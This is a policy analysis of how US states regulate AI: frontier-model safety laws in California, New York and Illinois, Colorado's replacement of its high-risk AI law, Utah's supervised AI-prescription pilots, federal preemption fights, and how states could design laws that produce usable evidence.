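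The threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and applies to the total computing used to train a model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceeded it in 2025 and 2026, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

New York took its revenue threshold directly from SB 53 and cut its fines by 90 percent, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. But it kept its own three-day reporting deadline and gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules. CSIS gives Illinois's ordinary deadline as 15 days, while Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* gives it as 72 hours. All three states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger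 of death or serious injury. California's longer deadline may make little practical difference after January, because a developer that has already reported an incident to New York has little reason to delay reporting it to California.

Illinois seems to have drawn on both earlier laws. Its thresholds follow California's and its fines match New York's. It added an annual audit, which California had considered twice and New York once, and a provision that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as reserving AI regulation to the state. Illinois had earlier used a similar provision to stop its cities from banning AVs.

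Other legislatures have used California's text as a template. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that Massachusetts's S. 2630 reproduces the text, while most of the bills in other states, including Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, add to it.

### Why the copying was mostly emulation

New York's legislators introduced their amendments on January 6, 2026, in the first week that California's SB 53 was in force, so they were emulating the law and can't have been learning from how it worked. Copying it still made sense, because different definitions of a frontier developer in the two states would have created extra legal work without making anyone safer.

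Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). By then Illinois could have drawn on six months of California's experience, which is not much for a law concerned with rare disasters. News about AI models may have mattered more. In April Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Even the White House, which opposed state AI laws, briefly considered reviewing such models before release. This news might have made it easier to keep the audit in the bill, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

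CSIS concludes that the states are "serving as laboratories of democracy," because the heaviest proposals failed and the modest ones became law. This is evidence about which bills can pass, but CSIS compares what the laws require rather than what has happened under them, so it does not show which rules prevent harm. According to CSIS, the rules look alike because the same few companies, experts and campaign groups took part in most of the debates, and state lawmakers coordinated with one another. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write the California report and lead a working group on the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Anthropic published a proposed framework for legislators to use. These connections closely resemble the national networks that Tyler and Gerken credit with developing state policy.

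These networks can spread companies' objections as well as good ideas. New York dropped its audit requirement after fierce opposition. AI companies had less to gain than AV companies by threatening to leave, since each law applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based. An AV company can avoid California's permits by running its cars in Texas, but an AI company would have to stop serving Californians to avoid the state's law. It is therefore hard to see a race to the bottom in these laws. New York weakened its bill to match California's, but Illinois then went further than either state.

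### Colorado rewrites a law that never took effect

Colorado regulated particular uses of AI rather than the largest models. SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, health care or a place at school. Developers and the businesses using their systems had a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, roughly, automated decisions that unlawfully disadvantage a protected group. The businesses also had to assess each system's likely effects.

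Polis signed the law with "reservations," according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend it in the regular 2025 session failed, and a special session that August only delayed its starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the law in the summer of 2026 while a replacement was pending.

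On May 14, 2026, Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about someone, the law instead requires businesses to disclose the tool's use, explain a bad outcome, let the person correct wrong data and offer a meaningful human review. The law also removes exemptions that some federally regulated businesses had, so it covers more companies but requires less of each. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's case delays it.

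Colorado's 2024 law never applied to anyone, so nobody observed how it worked. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the rewrite to growing concern about overregulation, which led Colorado to create a bipartisan legislative committee. The committee's report recommended the changes. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time."

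Revising a law at this stage has some merit. Businesses preparing for the deadline can find out what an impact assessment would cost before they have to file one, and legislatures should consider that information. But the benefits are still hidden, since a person whom an assessment would have saved from an unfair refusal by a bank has no way of knowing it. Early lessons therefore tend to favor lighter rules, as did the lessons that AV companies gave state officials.

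Other states had already begun to hesitate. In March 2025, almost a year before Colorado's law was first due to take effect, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill on high-risk AI, arguing that it would discourage investment and burden small firms. If Colorado influenced the veto at all, it did so through the debate over its law, to which businesses had contributed a great deal. Colorado's difficulties and the lobbying were largely the same thing, so it may not be possible to fully separate their effects on other states.

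### What text comparison shows about the spread of AI bills

Researchers have started to measure how much AI bills copy from each other. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of 1,804 state and federal bills, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with two model bills. One is from Workday, which makes software for personnel departments and has a stake in rules on automated hiring, and the other is from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

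A handful of bills each year resembled the Lawyers' Committee's model, including a bill in Congress that was very close to it. Bills resembling Workday's model were much less common in 2025 than in 2024. The decline came after Colorado passed its law, and the dispute there may have discouraged legislators. They may also have learned that the text came from a company, or Workday may have promoted it less. The 2025 data stop in April, which could explain part of the decline, although many legislatures introduce most of their bills before then.

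*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* analyzed more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025 and found that states rarely copied from each other. When they did, they mostly copied definitions, as one would expect from the AV laws, where definitions also spread more easily than other provisions. Legislatures repeated their own earlier bills much more often.

The frontier laws look quite different, since New York replaced whole sections of its act with text from California's. The two findings can both be true, because most bills fail and a legislator can introduce one without consulting anyone in another state. Matching a law already in force becomes much more important when a governor is deciding whether to sign a bill that affects a few very large companies. Averages over hundreds of bills will therefore miss some of the most important copying.

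Many state AI bills regulate nothing. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) classified 61.7% of state AI bills as regulatory and found that one in four would only create a task force or require a study or report. Pham and colleagues found that roughly 30% focused on task forces. A task force could help a state learn, but the studies that early AV laws called for are not an encouraging precedent.

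Economic trouble appears to affect AI lawmaking differently than it affected the first driverless-car laws. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found that rising unemployment and inflation were associated with less AI policymaking, whereas Nevada had authorized driverless cars in 2011 partly because its economy was in trouble. The paper also found that liberal legislators were more likely to vote for AI bills that protected consumers.

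### Utah's supervised prescriptions

Utah has the clearest plan for learning from its experiments. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement," which temporarily relaxes specified rules for one company. The Utah Department of Commerce says the purpose is to test the technology in a controlled, 12-month setting and gather data before making policy. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that the office's earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a system that helps diagnose dental conditions.

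In January 2026 the state let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew drugs in that class on its own. After that, doctors review a random sample of about 10% (Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*).

A second pilot began on October 5, this time for new prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI can prescribe acne treatments from a short list of products that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight:

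| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterward |
| After 500 | Checks a sample every week |

The first stage resembles testing an AV with a safety driver, except that the doctor has time to think. It also avoids the main fault of California's disengagement reports, because the doctor has to judge every case and the company can't decide which disagreements to count.

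These samples are large enough to reveal common mistakes. If the physician finds no serious errors among the first 100 patients, that would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%, since the chance of seeing none at that rate is (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no serious errors in 500 patients would lower the limit to about 0.6%. For Doctronic, 250 renewals in one class of drug with no serious errors would put the limit at about 1.2%.

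A serious reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 500 patients. Acne creams are therefore a sensible place to start, because mistakes with them are usually less dangerous than mistakes with heart medicine.

The design has no comparison group. To judge the AI, Utah would want to know how often a second doctor finds the same mistakes in human clinicians' decisions. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also be inclined to agree with it. Both problems would be fairly easy to fix, for example by including some cases that human clinicians had handled and not telling the reviewers which were which.

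Even so, these pilots test a state's rule more directly than most of the AV programs did. Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but it has suspended that requirement for a defined task and arranged for someone to check the results. Those results will apply to that task. A good record of prescribing for acne would be little evidence that the same kind of model gives safe advice in an open conversation.

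On April 20, 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That fall, Utah approved the acne pilot, dividing its reviews into more stages than Doctronic's. The board's objections may have prompted the extra stage, but the greater risk of starting a new treatment rather than renewing an old one could explain it just as well. Utah was still authorizing AI prescribing one company at a time and had not yet turned the pilots' results into a general rule.

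### Attempts to override the states

Congress nearly stopped most of this activity. A draft of the 2025 budget bill contained a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it before President Trump signed the bill that July (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy*).

Trump then tried to restrain the states with an executive order on December 11, 2025. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to withhold federal money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that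 would preempt state laws. Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz responded with a bill to undo the order, according to the Office of Senator Chris Murphy's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*.

The order did not stop New York from finishing its law or Illinois from passing one. It probably had more effect in Colorado, where it added to pressure that the governor and businesses were already applying. In Shipan and Volden's terms, pressure from the order is coercion, which makes Colorado's rewrite even weaker evidence of learning.

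Congress has since moved somewhat closer to the states' approach. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would also have required large developers to write safety plans and report critical incidents, much as California does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that some definitions differed. For example, the draft did not require a catastrophe's deaths or damage to come from a single incident.

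Charlie Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks and introduced the result in July as the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still objected because the bill would have displaced state laws on catastrophic risk immediately and permanently, while the private auditing market meant to oversee companies would have taken years to set up. Even the narrower preemption would have covered SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, the three catastrophic-risk laws from which Congress could have learned the most in writing a federal version.

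A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, in exchange for a federal duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

By December 4 the leading proposals had dropped the idea of displacing stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

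| Federal proposal | Who would evaluate models | Main power over developers | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Remain |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Developer needs approval before release | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards; government can limit how fast capabilities grow | Remain |

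Each of the three bills would set a federal minimum that states could exceed, whereas the SELF DRIVE Act would override many state rules on AVs. Hashim calls the change a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. But none of the three is close to passing. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

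The administration's campaign against state laws also remains unresolved. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC, which has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, was still arguing in late November that no president or agency can erase a state's AI law. The AI bills in Congress face the same early-January deadline as the AV bills. The New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on January 1, as is Colorado's replacement law unless xAI's suit delays it.

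## What separate state AI laws should be expected to teach

Governments learned from driverless cars under specific conditions: the cars operated in a known place, people could count their miles and see the harm they caused, a state could withdraw a permit, and a public body monitored them. Even where most of these conditions held, states learned more about which procedures were missing than about which rules made driving safer. Several of the conditions hold for AI used in hiring or medicine. Hardly any hold for the safety of the largest general-purpose models, so states should expect to learn much less about it from their separate laws.

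| Condition | Driverless vehicles | A frontier model | AI in hiring or medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation in one place | Cars drive on a state's roads | The same model reaches every state at once | The employer, clinic or patient is in a state |
| A count of exposure | Miles | Developers hold usage data; splitting it by state is hard | Applicants or prescriptions |
| Visible harm | Crashes and blocked streets | Diffuse, or too rare to count | A wrong prescription may surface; an unfair rejection seldom does |
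| A permit one state can withdraw | California's, and now Texas's | State laws rely on fines | Professional licenses; Utah's temporary agreements |
| A body that watches | Motor vehicle agencies, fire departments, federal investigators | Offices that receive companies' reports | Varies a great deal |

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

When a developer releases an AI model, people in all fifty states can usually use it the same day. Waymo's software is also much the same everywhere, but its cars drive on different streets and encounter different fire departments, and a state can regulate those interactions. A state law on frontier AI mostly concerns a developer's internal practices, which apply to all its customers.

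Developers know roughly where their direct users are, but many people reach a model through another company's product. California's incident reports will not supply the missing information about users. According to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report does not have to include how many people were using the model or where the harm occurred.

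Catastrophes are the hardest harm to learn from because usually none will happen, whether a law is good or useless. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and a good law would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% under a useless law and 95% under a good one, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence of which kind of law a state had. Fraud and bad advice are common enough to count, but a victim may not know that a model was involved.

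California's suspension of Cruise was so effective because the company could not carry passengers without a permit. No state has comparable power over a frontier developer. The closest substitute may be the state's own purchasing. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) describes an order by Governor Newsom to strengthen the standards for companies that sell AI to the state. Policy experts told Axios that the order might not have strong legal force but would influence companies that want California's business. A state can decide on its own to stop buying a model, but its residents can keep using it.

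*Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states with committees studying AI, 18 of which have published reports, and cites a finding that states with committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. That may only mean that states already interested in regulating AI set up committees. A committee that writes one report also lacks the regular information an agency gets from weekly incident reports.

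California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and its first annual report on them is due on January 1, 2027 (California Office of Emergency Services, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). But the annual report will be anonymized, and companies may redact their own disclosures to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). Other states could still learn what kinds of incidents occur, but they could not check whether the developer involved had followed its published safety framework.

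### The California effect

A strict rule in a large market can change practice far outside it. David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's long lead on car emission standards. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a volume of essays that grew out of Vogel's work, describes it as a race toward stricter rules, the opposite of a race to the bottom. The essays found some movement toward stricter standards, but also continued differences between countries.

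The evidence from pollution rules suggests that the California effect depends heavily on the product. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found evidence consistent with it in developing countries that export cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards. But *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined how much states made industry spend on reducing pollution in general from 1977 to 1994, and found "at best a minor role for California." A carmaker has to decide which cars to build for each market, whereas a factory in Ohio can sell its goods in California without meeting California's pollution rules.

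*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) explains when AI companies should likewise be expected to follow one market's strict rules everywhere. The market must be too valuable to abandon, its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, and making a separate version for other markets must cost more than it saves. The paper is about the European Union, but its reasoning applies to states.

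Suppose a developer has to change a model to sell it in California. Keeping the old version for other states would cost $30 million in extra training and testing, while selling the California version there would cost $5 million in lost sales. The developer will sell the California version everywhere. If California only requires an on-screen notice, a separate version might cost $100,000, and the developer may well show the notice only to Californians.

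Most frontier AI laws are expensive to comply with in only one state, because a developer cannot easily manage catastrophic risks for that state's users and not for others. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* concludes that SB 53 effectively sets a national compliance standard because most major AI companies operate in California. If so, one state can influence the whole country, but researchers will have no unaffected states to compare it with.

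It is too early to say how much SB 53 has changed developers' behavior. CSIS found that the leading developers already follow many of the practices that the new laws require, and a rule that matches existing practice changes little, either inside the state or beyond it. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, will be a better test of whether a state law's effects spread. Illinois is a much smaller market than California, but a developer cannot audit only the part of a model that people in Illinois use.

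### What two reporting deadlines can show

From January 2027, New York will give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both states will be dealing with the same models, so comparing them will be useful for only some purposes.

Suppose 30 incidents during 2027 meet both states' definitions, and developers report 27 of them to New York and 21 to California. Because the models are the same in both states, the difference must come from the reporting rules or how the states enforce them. Officials could also compare the New York report on each incident with the later one in California. It would be an argument for more time if 12 of the early reports had an important fact wrong, and for the shorter deadline if three of them let officials warn a hospital or a bank before an attack spread.

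This would be regulatory learning in the strict sense if one of the states then changed its deadline because of the results. But it would only work if developers filed separately in each state, because a company that sends its three-day report to both and never updates it will leave nothing to compare.

Now suppose New York's deadline also makes developers more careful, so that serious incidents across the country fall from 20 a year to 14. California's residents benefit as much as New York's, because the developers have improved the models that people in both states use. Comparing the two states would show no difference, and an official could wrongly conclude that the deadline had prevented no incidents.

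Comparing the country before and after the law would not help much either. With counts this small, a fall from 20 to 14 could easily be chance, because the difference has a standard error of √(20 + 14), or about 6. The models would also have changed during the year, so any improvement caused by the law would be mixed up with the effects of new capabilities, new safeguards and a different number of users.

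Whistleblower protection may be an exception, because employees work in a particular state even if the model they work on isn't tied to one. CSIS reports that California's law protects employees who raise concerns and that New York removed similar protections from its bill. Researchers could compare how often staff in the two states come forward. There would probably be too few cases for a statistical comparison, but a single well-documented warning could show whether the protection mattered, much as the Tempe investigation did for safety drivers.

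### Hiring, medicine and other local uses

There is more to observe under a law on how employers or doctors use AI. The best example so far is New York City's Local Law 144, which has been in force since July 2023 and covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. An independent auditor calculates an "impact ratio," which is the rate at which a tool selects people in one racial or gender group divided by the rate for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

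Employers published few audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only 19 in the first six months. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find 44 reports, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. One reason is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer can say its recruiters weigh several factors, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

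Enforcement was also poor. New York State's comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city's agency had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city handled complaints.

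These lessons are useful for anyone drafting a similar law, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), a paper from an auditing firm, gives its own list for other cities and states. It is unclear whether any government has used them. Colorado's replacement law covers tools that materially influence a decision, which looks broader than New York City's wording, but the published reasons for Colorado's rewrite concern overregulation, not New York's experience.

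The city's law has also not shown whether audits reduce discrimination. That would require hiring data from similar employers the law does not cover, which it does not collect. California had the same problem with its AV reports, because Arizona kept no matching records to compare them with.

Medicine offers a cleaner test because a state can change how doctors supervise an AI system without changing the system. Suppose one state requires a doctor to approve every AI prescription in advance, and another lets doctors check afterward. If serious errors reach patients in 2% of cases in the first state and 4% in the second, reviewers would need about 1,140 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A few busy clinics could supply that many, whereas detecting a doubling in AV injury crashes takes tens of millions of miles in each state.

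The division between local uses and national models is imperfect. Siegmann and Anderljung expected European rules to spread in practice for medical devices and for some software that manages workers, because a supplier would rather maintain one product. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. A vendor that corrects a biased hiring tool for New York City will probably correct it everywhere, so comparing cities would not reveal the benefit. The steps that the employer or clinic takes remain local, such as telling an applicant why the software rejected them or having a doctor look at the case.

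### Which mechanism to expect

These differences lead to different predictions about how each kind of law will spread.

| Type of law | Mechanism likely to dominate | Reason | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model safety | Emulation, then coercion if Congress acts | Results are scarce, and a few large developers want matching text | A state changes a safety duty because of incident data |
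| AI in medicine | Regulatory learning, with free riding | States license medical practice and can review individual cases | Other states copy Utah before it publishes results |
| AI in hiring and similar decisions | Learning how to draft and enforce, mixed with lobbying | Gaps in coverage are visible, but benefits are not | New laws repeat New York City's definition unchanged |
| Chatbots used by children | Emulation | Voters want quick action, and few results exist | Legislatures wait for evaluations of the first laws |

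Forum shopping is most likely in medicine, because a company that wants to use AI to prescribe needs a state to relax its licensing rules and will go where officials are willing. That is not necessarily bad, since some state has to host the first trial. But it could become a race to the bottom if other states offered looser supervision to attract the same companies before Utah's reviews had shown whether Utah's supervision was adequate.

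A company that offers frontier models gains little by moving its offices, because the laws apply where its users are. It is more likely to pressure a state by threatening to withdraw a service. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that smaller companies might leave states where compliance is too hard (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Researchers can easily check that prediction by recording which services leave a state after a law takes effect and whether they come back.

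### What state variety offers

States can act when Congress does not. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president had warned them not to. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which Congress still has not done. Other states can benefit from California's requirement, as Texas benefited when California suspended Cruise.

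Separate state laws are a weaker hedge against mistakes for AI than they were for cars. A California official who receives an alarming report can investigate and seek a fine, but there is no permit to suspend. States also cannot hedge against one another's mistakes if the strictest rule applies everywhere in practice. R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* makes a similar complaint, that California's bills would bind every American technology company unless federal law preempted them.

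State laws also give lawmakers practice in drafting. Nobody knew in 2021 how employers would interpret the words "substantially assist," which have since caused visible trouble. A national law with the same flaw would have been harder to avoid and perhaps harder to amend. But other lawmakers can learn from a first attempt only if someone investigates it. In New York, that took academic researchers and a state comptroller with the power to audit a city agency.

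Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel as Schruers that states are "laboratories of democracy" that give Congress examples to build on. His bill would require published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. He withdrew it in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it. Laws like California's show Congress that such a bill can pass in a state full of AI companies, but this kind of evidence favors rules that companies will tolerate. The most demanding bills failed, so nobody has seen how they would have worked.

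### What a single rule offers

The usual argument for a national law is cost. Mallinson and colleagues distinguish the effort of finding out what each state requires from the expense of complying with all of it, and cite research suggesting that more people start businesses when rules vary less. Mercatus Center's *Gray Areas in States and Local Tech Regulation* reports that critics of state control point to Audi, which kept its most advanced driver assistance out of the United States because the rules were unclear. Schruers told the panel about online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it.

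That kind of conflict is a real problem, but Congress doesn't need to displace every state law to solve it. Alan Butler of EPIC, a privacy group, replied that courts can already resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law, and that Congress should match the strongest state protections. The cost argument is also weaker for frontier model laws than for hiring or online safety laws, because the main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue and the states have copied much of each other's text.

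R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* notes that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress had failed to pass national laws on autonomous vehicles, and argues that earlier deployment would have prevented many of those deaths. It probably would have prevented some. But most states that now permit driverless cars still have no driverless service, so the law was often not what held companies back. In 2018, for example, Uber's test cars could not reliably predict the path of a person crossing the road with a bicycle.

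The better argument for a national rule on frontier models is that states would learn little from setting their own. If every state is using the same model, passing fifty different safety laws doesn't create separate experiments to compare. The harm also crosses state borders, since a model that helps someone attack a power grid endangers people in states that never regulated it. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

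That division fits what the states can test, but only if a federal law exists before state laws lose their force. Fiefia criticized a proposed three-year preemption of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Mallinson and colleagues add that federal action can crowd out useful state policies, because states turn their attention elsewhere. A federal minimum that states may exceed, like those in the leading bills of December 2026, would let them respond to new risks.

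### Laws designed to produce evidence

States could learn more if they collected the same data, even if their rules differ. A common incident form would add to California's four items the model version, when the harm began, when the developer discovered it, how many people it affected, and where they were. Each incident needs an identification number shared across states so that three states do not count one event three times. States could also borrow the severity levels in the European Union's code of practice, which CSIS describes. The code allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

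Companies would also have to report how much people use their systems. Makers of hiring tools would report the number of applicants screened in each state, and makers of medical AI the number of prescriptions written. Frontier developers could give approximate numbers of users by state, though these would leave out people who use the model through other products. Officials could keep company figures confidential and publish totals, as long as qualified researchers could see enough detail to connect incidents with use.

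Few states will pay to match records if most of the benefit goes to other states, a problem that Callander and Harstad's model explains. Federal grants could reduce this problem by covering the cost. The Mercatus Center suggests model laws and interstate compacts to reduce the differences between states' technology rules. A compact limited to data would be easier to agree on and would leave more of those differences to compare.

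Staggered start dates can help a state measure the effects of rules on local uses of AI. A state might apply a new hiring rule to half its counties in January and the rest a year later, choosing the order by lottery. If the most willing counties went first, any difference in results might come from their enthusiasm rather than the rule. Each large employer that hires across county lines would need a single start date, because otherwise it would apply the rule in all its counties as soon as the first was covered. Staggering a frontier safety law by state would show very little, because developers would likewise apply it everywhere at once.

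In 2023, Mallinson and colleagues proposed studying the differences among states. They suggested examining how licensing and liability rules affect the use of AVs, how TikTok bans affect social media activity, and whether transparency about algorithms builds public trust. They also suggested studying how companies assign responsibility for decisions made by AI, whether uneven rules lead to unequal treatment, and whether highly technical policies spread differently from simpler ones. Most of these questions suit laws on particular uses. The researchers caution that states may learn from each other's experiments, but this is not guaranteed.

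The national database of AV laws records what states enacted, but a database of AI laws would also need to record results and reasons. Best, Robles and Mallinson argue in *The future of AI politics, policy, and business* that companies and regulators will have to work together. That is probably true, because companies hold most of the data, but such cooperation is also a reason to have an independent evaluator assess each law, audit the agency in charge and publish the findings. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* suggests judging SB 53 by whether its reports reveal meaningful patterns or become routine filings. An evaluator could check this.

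Finally, a legislature can commit to using the results. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology may advise legislators on which companies the law should cover, according to California Assembly analysts, but that advice doesn't cover whether the reports are useful. A stronger review clause would set a date, name the evidence that officials must consider, and require them to publish a reason for keeping or changing the rule. Utah, for example, could decide now that doctors must keep approving a class of AI prescriptions in advance until blinded reviewers have checked 1,000 of them and found serious errors in fewer than 1%. It could also decide that advance approval will return if a later sample does worse.
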